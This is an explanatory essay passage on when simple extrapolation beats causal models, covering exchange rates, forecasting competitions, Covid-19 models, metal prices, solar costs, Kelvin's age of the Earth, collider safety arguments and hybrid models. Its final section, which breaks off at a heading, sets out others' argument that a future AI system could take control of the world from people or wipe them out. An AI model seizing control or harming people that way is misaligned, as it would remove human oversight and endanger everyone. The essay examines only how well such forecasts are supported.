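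Most of these studies compare a hybrid with an uncorrected numerical forecast, which is easier to beat than the best learned model. In 2025, ECMWF held a harder test, a real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. The winner corrected the biases of both ECMWF's physics model and AIFS, and came first for every variable and lead time, ahead of six forecasting centres and AIFS itself. But such corrections rely on past errors, so they may fail in weather unlike any in the data used to fit them.

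## Why do simple extrapolations often beat causal models of economies and epidemics?

In economics and epidemiology, forecasts that ignore causes have often been at least as accurate as forecasts from causal models. Economists and epidemiologists know many of the causes, but they have to estimate how strongly each one acts, often from only a few years of data, and their models leave some causes out. Weather forecasters, by contrast, know the equations for motion and heat, and thousands of instruments measure the atmosphere every day.

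### Exchange rates

The major currencies began to float against one another in March 1973, and economists soon developed several causal models of exchange rates. For instance, if the US money supply grows faster than Germany's, a dollar should buy fewer marks. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three of these models. In the most detailed one, the exchange rate depends on how two countries differ in money supply, income, short-term interest rates and expected inflation, and on each country's accumulated trade balance. Including a constant, this model has seven numbers to estimate.

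They estimated these numbers from the data available at the time of each forecast, beginning with the 45 months up to November 1976. They forecast exchange rates up to 12 months ahead, added a month of data, and repeated the process until June 1981. They also gave the models an advantage over real forecasters by using the actual later values of money, income and the other inputs.

The models had fitted past data reasonably well, but they almost never forecast better than a random walk, which here means a forecast of no change. The table shows root mean square errors for forecasts a year ahead in one version of the test, which used price levels instead of money supplies. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

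| Dollar against | No change | Best causal model | Worst causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 13.0% | 15.3% | 17.5% |
| Japanese yen | 18.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| British pound | 10.0% | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Average of ten currencies | 8.7% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The no-change forecast usually did best, but its 18% error for the yen was still large. Causal models did better in a few cases. For the yen against the mark, one had an error of 16.0% a year ahead, compared with 19.4% for no change.

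Because the models had the true inputs, bad forecasts of those inputs can't explain the result. Meese and Rogoff considered several other explanations. There may have been too little data to estimate the parameters well. The parameters may have shifted after the two oil shocks of the 1970s or changes in policy. The models may also have described some causes badly, such as expected inflation, which nobody can observe directly. A companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), took the parameters from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still did worse at horizons under a year, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

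Currencies are also unusually hard to forecast because traders act on news as soon as it arrives, so today's rate already reflects what they expect. Engel, Mark and West argue in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* that beating a random walk is therefore too strict a test, since even a correct model may imply that changes are nearly unpredictable. This is a good defence of models that have only today's information, but a weaker one for models that were given the later values of their inputs, since those values should have helped to explain the later movements.

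The models have since improved. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, repeated the test with a similar model that also includes measures of global financial stress. They estimated it from 20 years of data at a time and again gave it the actual values of its inputs. In 1995 the model was significantly better than a random walk only for the Canadian dollar. By August 2023 it was significantly better for all seven currencies in the main test. Part of that change came from adding forecasts to the test over time, since a larger sample makes a small advantage easier to detect. But the model also fits recent data better, accounting for 24–38% of the monthly variation in these currencies from 1999 to 2023, compared with 5–14% from 1973 to 1998.

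Engel and Wu credit central banks, which now respond firmly to inflation, so self-fulfilling expectations have less effect on currencies. If Engel and Wu are right, stable policy made the parameters more stable, whereas Lucas described how changes in policy shift them.

However, their statistical test allows for noise from estimating parameters, so a model can pass it without having smaller errors than a no-change forecast. The model also fits the yen and the Swiss franc poorly, and explaining a currency's movements with later inputs is easier than forecasting them. In *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century* (2023), the same two economists found little evidence against a random walk after correcting for small samples. But Jackson and Magkonis, in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors and found that one simple kind of causal model does beat a random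 walk. It assumes that exchange rates tend to even out price differences between countries. Forecasts also did better at longer horizons.

### Why adding a true cause can make a forecast worse

Statisticians divide a method's average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + chance

Bias is the average error a method would make across many different samples of data. Variance measures how much its forecasts would change between samples, because each sample gives different parameter estimates. Chance is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

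Suppose a currency rises by an average of 0.2% a month because inflation differs between two countries, while news moves it at random by about 3% a month. A no-change forecast ignores the rise, so a year ahead it is 2.4% too low on average. A causal model includes the rise, but an economist has to estimate its size from past data. With 45 months of data, the standard error is 3% ÷ √45, or 0.45% a month, so the estimate could be as low as −0.7% or as high as 1.1%.

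| Forecast 12 months ahead | Bias² | Variance | Chance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.8 | 0 | 108 | 10.7% |
| Causal model, 45 months of data | 0 | 28.8 | 108 | 11.7% |
| Causal model, 240 months of data | 0 | 5.4 | 108 | 10.6% |

With 45 months of data, the no-change forecast has smaller errors than the causal model, even though only the causal model is correct. Leaving out a true cause improves a forecast whenever the cause's real effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. In this example, the causal model needs 225 months of data, almost 19 years, to match the no-change forecast. If the currency rose by 1% a month instead, the typical error of the no-change forecast would be 15.9%, and the causal model would be much more accurate with 45 months of data. A model with more causes has more numbers to estimate, and each adds variance. Meese and Rogoff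 likewise note that imposing a roughly correct restriction tends to improve forecasts. The no-change forecast restricts every cause's effect to zero.

Missing causes put a causal model at the greatest disadvantage to simple extrapolation at short horizons. Suppose a model calculates a quantity from its known causes, which raise it by 1% a month, but causes missing from the model keep the true level about 5% higher. The model's forecasts are about 5% too low at every horizon. A no-change forecast repeats the latest measurement, which reflects all causes, even unknown ones. It is 1% too low after a month and about 12% too low after a year, so it is more accurate than the model for the first four months and less accurate from the sixth. Forecasters who notice the gap can add it to the model's output, roughly as the economists Lucas criticised did when they kept adjusting their equations.

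### Forecasting competitions

The same trade-off affects methods that don't model causes, because a complex curve also has more numbers to estimate. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported that simple methods forecast about as well as sophisticated ones. According to *M1 competition*, a page from MOFC, the forecasting centre Makridakis founded, statisticians replied that this was impossible. Makridakis then organised a series of competitions in which experts forecast the same data without seeing the later values.

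The first Makridakis forecasting competition, published in 1982, confirmed that complex statistical methods do not necessarily forecast more accurately than simple ones. A simple method was also among the best performers in the third, published in 2000. Green and Armstrong (2015), who with a third forecaster had earlier recommended a no-change forecast for global temperature, reviewed 32 papers that compared simple and complex methods. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of them, and in the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased errors by 27% on average.

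Complex methods won the next two competitions. The winner of the fourth was a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, which improved on a simple average of standard methods by about 9%. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of several forecasts. Averaging reduces variance because the errors of different methods partly cancel.

Machine learning methods won the fifth M competition, in which entrants forecast retail sales (*M5 accuracy competition*, 2020). In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) call this strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate than simple ones, contrary to four decades of findings.

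Bias and variance help explain the change. Entrants in the fifth competition had daily sales for thousands of related products in the same shops, so they could estimate one flexible model from all the products. The extra data reduced the variance, so flexibility improved the forecasts. Even so, a simple smoothing method beat more than nine in ten teams.

In the sixth competition, held in 2022 and 2023, teams made forecasts about the returns on shares and investment funds. Most did worse than a forecast that treated every asset alike. This fits the experience with currencies, since investors had already acted on most of what the teams knew.

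These competitions are weak evidence about how well causal models forecast, because most entrants' methods, both simple and complex, relied on patterns in past data. They do show that simplicity helps when data are too scarce to estimate a more complex model, but has no advantage in itself.

### Two weeks of Covid-19

Many epidemic models use the renewal equation, which calculates new infections from recent ones:

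expected infections today = R × (w₁ × infections yesterday + w₂ × infections two days ago + …)

R is the average number of people each patient infects. The weights w add up to 1 and describe how infectious a patient is on each day after catching the disease. The SIR model, which divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, can produce the same epidemic. In that model, R falls as the susceptible share of the population shrinks, so an epidemic that starts with an R of 2.5 peaks when 60% of people have been infected.

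Forecasts from this equation are sensitive to R. If R is 1.2 and infections pass from one person to the next every 4.2 days, daily infections grow by 84% in two weeks. If R is 1.3, they grow by 140%. The second forecast of daily infections is 31% higher than the first after two weeks and about three times as high after two months.

In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) tested two mechanistic models based on the renewal equation against three statistical ones. They used reported cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York from March 2020 to March 2021. Each week they fitted every model to the previous two months of cases and forecast the next two weeks. The statistical models extended recent levels, trends and weekly cycles, without modelling infection.

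The statistical models were at least as accurate overall. The best of the five, a flexible curve-fitting method called a Gaussian process, came first in all six states, although its lead over one mechanistic model was not statistically significant for forecasts two weeks ahead. The statistical models were also better at predicting weeks when cases would jump by more than 25%.

The mechanistic models could gain little from their mechanism because they estimated R from recent cases and assumed it would stay about the same, which is close to extending the recent growth rate. As Banholzer and colleagues point out, both kinds of model assumed nothing would change, and neither could predict a new restriction or people deciding to stay at home. In Arizona, most of the models forecast too many cases around the peak of January 2021 and missed the decline that followed. Banholzer and colleagues also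 cite a study of Germany and Poland in which a group's combined forecasts were more accurate than mechanistic models, perhaps because people could take account of restrictions as governments introduced them.

The comparison is limited because Banholzer and colleagues made their forecasts afterwards, with corrected data instead of the incomplete counts available in 2020, and did not test a full SIR model. But their result agrees with earlier evidence. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) found that mechanistic and statistical models performed about equally on seasonal flu and dengue, with a slight advantage for statistical ones.

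### Bell curves and vaccines

Statistical forecasts failed badly in the spring of 2020 when forecasters extended them much further ahead. Examples include the cubic model that the White House publicised and the early model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, whose forecasts many US officials followed. The IHME model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths, using places such as Wuhan, where deaths had already peaked, as a guide to the shape.

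On 8 April, IHME forecast about 60,000 US deaths by early August, using a bell curve, which falls as fast as it rises. The country passed that number before the end of April. Deaths had risen quickly and then declined slowly, because restrictions held R only a little below 1 in many places. In early May, IHME added a model of transmission and raised its forecast to about 134,000. More than 150,000 people had died by early August.

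The models that did well in the six states made weaker assumptions. They assumed that recent growth would continue for two weeks, and a week later they started again with new data. IHME's bell curve fixed the shape of the whole epidemic months in advance. A method this rigid has low variance but can have a very large bias, and in a forecast for August that bias can grow for months.

An official needs a mechanistic model to predict a vaccine's effect, even over the next two weeks. Suppose R is 1.2, and a vaccine fully protects 30% of the people who could still catch the disease. If people mix at random, R falls to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, and daily infections drop by about 44% in two weeks instead of rising by 84%. A curve fitted to past cases can't predict this drop because it has no term for immunity. Banholzer and colleagues, whose results favour statistical models, still recommend mechanistic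 ones for studying vaccines and new variants.

The renewal equation is less helpful for forecasting the effect of a lockdown. If contacts fall by 30%, R falls by about 30% too, but an epidemiologist can't use the equation to calculate how many people will obey the rules. They have to estimate that from past lockdowns or data on people's movements.

### The price of five metals

Long-range forecasts from a mechanism can go wrong when the forecaster knows one cause and overlooks another that opposes it. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to use up natural resources and make them much more expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices back down. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes their bet. Ehrlich chose chromium,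 copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they put $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

The result of the bet depends heavily on the starting year, though people often cite it as proof that resources are not running out. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) worked out who would have won from every starting year between 1900 and 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of these bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 was one of his 15 worst, and the decade from 1998 would have been his best.

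That doesn't show that Ehrlich was right either. The 99 bets overlap, so they cover only about ten separate decades, and winning six out of ten is weak evidence. The data also end in 2008, after a steep rise in prices. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately over successive decades up to 2020, each man won about half the time.

The longer record is closer to Simon's view. Inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals are similar to those in 1900, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found much the same for coal, oil and gas over 140 years. Costs rise as companies use up the deposits that are easiest to reach, and fall as technology improves. Ehrlich's forecast relied mainly on depletion. To derive the flat trend from both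 causes, a forecaster would need to know how strong each one is. A no-change forecast doesn't require that knowledge, though it can still be badly wrong over a single decade.

### The cost of solar power

The cost of solar power has fallen for decades. Way and colleagues compared that fall with 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 that nine teams made using detailed models of energy and the economy.

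| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Fastest projection | under 6% | above 54 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

A simple trend did far better. Wright's law is the observation that the cost of some technologies falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (total production ÷ starting production)^(−b)

TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports an industry roadmap's estimate that solar panel prices fall 26% per doubling. At that rate, b is about 0.43, and ten doublings cut the price by 95%. Way and colleagues report that a forecast published in 2010, using Wright's law, was much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any projection made at the time by the energy modellers or the International Energy Agency.

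Many of the detailed models also used Wright's law, but with added limits. Without these, the models would have projected a switch to solar power faster than seemed possible, so modellers capped how quickly it could spread and set a minimum cost. Real costs then fell below many of those minimums. The limits all pushed the projections in the same direction, so the errors came more from bias than variance. The modellers called their results projections, conditional on assumptions about policy and growth, but even the most favourable assumptions gave costs that were far too high.

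In earlier tests, researchers applied Wright's law to 50 technologies, using only the data available at each starting date to set the trend. They made about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. As in Meese and Rogoff's test, the forecasts used the actual later values of the input, in this case production. That advantage probably mattered little, because forecasts that assumed a constant percentage fall in cost each year, and so needed no production figures, were about equally accurate. Way and colleagues decided against models with more causes, such as research spending and patents, warning that with so little data, the extra parameters can lead to poor forecasts.

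A forecaster still has to know which technologies will follow such a trend. Most don't become steadily cheaper. The cost of nuclear power has risen, and the cost of capturing carbon dioxide for use in oil wells has not fallen in 50 years. Way and colleagues rely on the finding that technologies that have improved steadily tend to keep improving at a similar rate, which is itself an extrapolation. The detailed models did better on established fuels such as coal and oil than on solar power.

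More recent reviews have found the same bias. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a study of 150 long-term scenarios for solar power, wind power and batteries, which concluded that the scenarios overestimated costs. According to pv magazine USA, about half of the projections for 2050 are no lower than today's prices, and some projections for large solar plants are 30% higher.

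The trend paused in 2025. TaiyangNews reports that the price of solar panels rose by 9%, to $0.09 per watt, after a sharp fall the year before. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that the cost of solar electricity rose by 1%, although the cost of building solar plants fell by 6%. One year is too short to show that the trend has ended, especially because Chinese manufacturers had been selling panels very cheaply in a price war that their industry is now trying to stop.

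Panel shipments also stayed level in 2025, at 706 gigawatts. While production was growing exponentially, Wright's law and a constant yearly fall in costs gave nearly the same forecast. If shipments remain level, each doubling of total production will take longer than the last, so Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more and more slowly. Extending the yearly trend instead predicts that they will keep falling as fast as before.

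## How can a forecaster allow for errors in a model and combine it with past data?

Solar power became cheaper than even the energy modellers' lowest projection. A forecaster's stated range usually covers uncertainty about a model's inputs but seldom the chance that the model itself is wrong.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a famous mistake of this kind in the nineteenth century. He was calculating a date in the past, but he used a mechanistic model just as a forecaster would. He assumed that the Earth began as molten rock at about 3,900°C, solidified, and has been cooling from the surface inwards ever since. The cool outer layer thickens with time, so the older the planet is, the more slowly the temperature rises with depth:

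age = (starting temperature ÷ temperature rise per metre)² ÷ (π × diffusivity)

Diffusivity measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and Kelvin put it at about 37 square metres a year. Measurements in several parts of the world suggested that the ground gets 36°C hotter with each kilometre of depth. These figures give an age for the Earth of about 100 million years.

Kelvin allowed for uncertainty in the measurements and estimated that the Earth was 24 to 400 million years old. It is actually about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times the top of that range. Better measurements would not have helped him. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), today's best values in the same model give 24 to 96 million years, a narrower range that is even further from the true age.

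Kelvin wrongly assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth as it does through a rigid solid, as his former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895. If the deep interior flows, even very slowly, it keeps bringing heat up towards the surface, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface lasts much longer. Perry calculated that a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior would fit the measurements at any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Kelvin knew from studies of tides that the Earth is as rigid as steel, but Perry answered that rock could be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. In a reply published in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin attacked a different suggestion of Perry's, that rock conducts heat better when it is hot.

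Adding radioactive heat from within the Earth to Kelvin's model barely changes its estimate of the Earth's age, because in 100 million years heat can reach the surface of a rigid Earth only from the outer 100 kilometres or so. Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity therefore explains little of his error, though many people think it was the cause.

Kelvin was confident partly because he had also calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than 100 million years. The two results agreed, but his estimate for the Sun was also wrong, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. Geologists thought the rocks recorded a far longer history. They couldn't reliably estimate its length, but their evidence didn't depend on how heat moves through the Earth, so it was a good reason to doubt the model.

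Kelvin could have allowed for that doubt by giving some weight to a second model. Suppose he had given Perry's model a 10% chance of being right and had treated all ages for the Earth up to 2.5 billion years as equally likely under it. The top of his 95% range would then have been about 1.9 billion years.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same idea to very unlikely disasters. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound. Then

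P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A scientist's calculation supplies only P(X | A), while the people at risk need to know P(X).

Suppose scientists calculate that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening. Suppose also that their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is about 1 in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total risk is therefore about 1 in 10 million, about a hundred times the calculated risk.

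| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 910,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 9.9 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 million |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, but for tiny ones it sets a minimum for the total that a more favourable calculation can't lower. The only ways to lower that minimum are to make a flaw less likely or to find other reasons for thinking the disaster won't happen.

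When a calculated risk is almost zero, the possibility of a flaw in the calculation should raise the forecast. The true risk could be lower still, but nearly every alternative is higher. For the same reason, doubt about an argument should lower a forecast that something is almost certain.

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate how often arguments are flawed. A study of biomedical research put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, after adjusting for the weaker scrutiny that most journals receive. This is a rough guide at best, because many flawed papers are never retracted, and physics may have a different rate.

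They also suggest examining an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. A slip can spoil the calculations, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. They class Kelvin's error as a failure of theory because nobody then knew about radioactivity. But Perry needed no new physics to correct Kelvin, so the error was in the model, and a critic could find it at the time.

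The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument for safety is unsound. A flaw in the argument doesn't make disaster likely, just as a flaw in a proof doesn't make the theorem false. A forecaster can start by asking how likely the disaster would seem if nobody had made the argument. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why using their formula doesn't mean avoiding harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it.

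### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened at CERN, some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists argued that any black hole the collider might make should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had ever observed Hawking radiation, so the argument depended on an untested prediction.

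CERN's safety group therefore looked for evidence from the past. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that, since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck it with at least as much energy as the LHC's collisions. Each of the collider's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

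However, the Earth's survival of cosmic ray collisions doesn't rule out danger from slow, uncharged black holes. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving at great speed. The Earth would stop a fast black hole that had an electric charge, but an uncharged one would fly straight through. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so some of what they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

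Giddings and Mangano (2008) closed this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* by using white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop even uncharged black holes. They assumed that Hawking radiation doesn't exist and that the black holes somehow lose their charge. Under these assumptions, a black hole's growth rate would depend on the distance at which gravity, made stronger by hidden extra dimensions, returns to its ordinary form.

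If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to do any harm. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

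The check is independent of the theory of Hawking radiation, but it relies on other physics, such as how black holes absorb matter and what cosmic rays are made of. It also relies on few stars. Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. According to *The Black Hole Case*, neutron stars are denser but didn't provide conclusive evidence, because their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays too much.

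The LHC could be dangerous only if the argument from Hawking radiation and the argument from white dwarfs both failed. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. Agreement alone isn't enough, though, because two arguments can share a mistake. Kelvin assumed in both of his calculations that there was no undiscovered source of energy. The two arguments about black holes have less in common, because one concerns quantum theory and the other the survival of stars.

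Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments but did not think it settled the matter. For illustration, they set an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths and assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overconfident to assume this without further argument. That seems too cautious, because even if the safety case were flawed, disaster would still require extra dimensions, the failure of Hawking radiation and the loss of charge. But they were right that nobody can justify extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

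Physicists had already found a flaw in the safety case for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument. Their upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, below the two in a billion from an earlier analysis. Experts can therefore miss a flaw in an important argument, though correcting it may not change the conclusion.

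### Multiplying the steps of an argument

The earlier analysis for that American collider had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. That is over a million times the yearly risk calculated in the analysis.

Confidence falls much faster when the steps are less certain. Suppose a traveller has to make six train connections to get home, with a 90% chance of making each one. If the connections are independent, the chance of making all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

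A storm can delay every train, so a traveller's connections may fail together. Suppose a traveller has to make six connections. On half of all days each one is certain, and on the other half each has an 80% chance. The average for each connection is 90%, and multiplying the six averages gives a 53% chance of making them all, but the actual chance is 63%. With the same averages, it could be anywhere from 40%, if no two connections ever fail on the same day, to 90%, if they always fail together. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. In this example, a traveller who has already made five connections has a 95% chance of making the sixth.

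The traveller may also have other ways to get home. If there are two, each with an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of getting home rises from 53% to 70%. An estimate for one chain of events is therefore only a lower limit on the probability of the outcome. People can also make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into more steps. If someone splits each connection into two parts and gives each part a 90% chance, the estimate for the original route drops from 53% to 28%, although the journey is the same.

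A forecaster can also allow for errors in the steps of an argument. If six independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the argument has a 53% chance of being sound. If the conclusion would have a 50% chance of being true without the argument, its overall probability is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5, or 77%.

### Tide tables

Kelvin also helped develop one of the most successful combinations of a mechanism with past data, the method behind tide tables. The Moon and Sun raise the tides, and their motions determine how often each part of the tide repeats. The height of the water is a sum of waves:

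height = average level + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Each frequency ω comes from astronomy. For example, the main lunar wave repeats every 12.42 hours and the main solar wave every 12 hours. Each A is the height of a wave, and each φ sets its timing. Both depend on the shape of the coast and seabed in ways that are hard to calculate, so forecasters estimate A and φ from past water levels at the port.

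Suppose the records show a lunar wave of 2 metres and a solar wave of 0.7 metres. When the two peak together, high water is 2.7 metres above average. About a week later, the lunar peak coincides with the solar trough, and high water is only 1.3 metres above average. A forecaster can calculate the height of high water for dates years ahead after measuring the waves for a much shorter time.

Taking the frequencies from astronomy prevents a large error. If a forecaster instead estimated the period of the lunar wave from a short record and was wrong by 32 seconds, the error would grow with every tide. After a year, the forecast would show the lunar wave at its highest when it was at its lowest.

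Forecasters have to rely on the records for whatever the astronomy leaves out, so the method fails if those factors change. Dredging a harbour, for example, can alter the heights and timings of the waves, and forecasters then need new measurements. They also have to forecast storm surges separately, because wind and air pressure don't follow the Moon's cycles.

### Recent hybrid models

Researchers now use machine learning to supply the parts of a model they can't derive. In *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026) start with a list of possible terms for an equation and keep those that best explain how a quantity changes. They then let some of the equation's parameters vary over time and predict them from the weather.

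They tested the method on two simulated systems, an epidemic and a population of consumers living on a resource. They also used real measurements of gases near oil-sands ponds in Alberta and of cyanobacteria in Alberta lakes. The table gives average errors as a percentage of each series' range. The forecasts covered 30 days, except those for cyanobacteria, which covered five monthly observations.

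| Series | Hybrid, fitted data | Hybrid, forecast | Same method with fixed parameters, forecast | Best pure learning, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people (simulated) | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.0% | about 21% |
| Consumers (simulated) | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.0% |
| Methane | 1.9% | 12.0% | 24.5% | over 16% |
| Cyanobacteria | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

For most series, the hybrid's forecast errors were at least twice as large as its errors on the data used to fit it. Varying the parameters helped most when the real ones changed, as in the simulated epidemic, and gave no advantage for the consumers, whose simulated parameters were constant. With settings chosen beforehand, forecast errors ranged from about 3% to 12%. Chakraborty and colleagues highlight errors below 6%, which they got by choosing the best settings after seeing the outcomes.

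A neural network without any equation gave the best forecasts of cyanobacteria, but five observations are too few to show that it generally predicts them better. The hybrid was much more accurate elsewhere, but it had the advantage of starting each forecast from the current value of the series, while the pure learning models received only outside variables such as the weather. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test a no-change forecast, which might have done well because they had smoothed the data over 30 observations.

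Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, give a clearer test of what happens outside the training range. They wanted to choose the right dose of propofol, an anaesthetic. Their hybrid adds a learned correction to a known equation:

rate of change = known equation + learned correction

The known equation came from a study of 24 adults and describes how the drug moves between the blood and other tissues. A newer model, based on about 1,000 people, generated the "true" answer for each patient. The patients' ages, weights and other details came from the hospital records of 12,155 real patients, but the learned parts were trained only on people aged 60 or under with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or less.

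| Patients | Best doses | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | Pure learning | Hybrid | Known equation |
| Over 60 or BMI over 30 | Hybrid | Pure learning | Known equation |
| Over 60 and BMI over 30 | Hybrid | Known equation | Pure learning |

Pure learning did best where it had plenty of similar patients to learn from, and worst where the patients differed most from those in its training data. The hybrid never did worst, but the test favoured it in two ways. The equation divides the body into the same kinds of compartment as the model that generated the true answers, so it was bound to have roughly the right form. The equation was also based on 24 adults aged 26 to 81, so it already reflected data from older people.

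Meir and colleagues warn that adding a learned correction to a known mechanism helps only when the mechanism is partly right. If the mechanism is badly wrong, a model learned from data alone may do better, and if it is already accurate, the correction may just add noise.

### When the better forecast gives the worse decision

The most accurate model may not be the most useful one. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a manager who had to balance fishing against the conservation of cormorants, which eat the same fish. One model forecast the populations accurately, but the best policy under that model achieved only 38% of the possible benefit. A less accurate model led to a nearly optimal policy.

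Boettiger uses a simpler fishery to explain how this can happen. To get the largest catch over many years, a manager should keep the stock near the size at which it grows fastest. One model was close to the true growth rate at most stock sizes but put the peak at too small a stock, so a manager who used it would overfish. The other model was far off on the growth rate but led to the right policy because it put the peak in the right place.

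The manager who overfished would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the model correctly predicted the poor catches that followed. Boettiger also simulated a manager who began 99% sure of the more useful model and updated that belief by comparing forecasts with outcomes. After one round, this manager had switched almost entirely to the more accurate model, and both the stock and the catches ended up lower than if the manager had never updated that belief.

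These simulations show that the trap is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Boettiger suggests avoiding it by considering a wider range of models and choosing policies that work acceptably under many of them. A manager could also reduce fishing for a while to see how the stock grows at sizes it never reaches under the preferred policy. Models could also be scored by the decisions they lead to, as Meir and colleagues did with doses. That is easy in a simulation, but in a real fishery nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

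## Do the physics and climate examples support forecasts of an unprecedented AI catastrophe?

No AI system has ever taken control of the world from people or wiped them out. Some of those who expect a future system to do so argue that the lack of a precedent matters little, because physicists and climate scientists have made sound forecasts without one. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Past events say little about the future when new causes are at work.
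2. Known causes can support a forecast of something that has never happened, as they did for nuclear chain reactions and for warming from CO2.
3. The causes that would make advanced AI dangerous are known well enough.
4. People can therefore forecast the danger without a precedent.

Physics and climate science give good evidence that forecasts of unprecedented events can succeed. But most of the serious disagreement about forecasting an AI catastrophe is over whether anyone understands the dangers of AI well enough to do it, and the physics and climate examples are not evidence on that question.

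### Moore's Law with faster engineers

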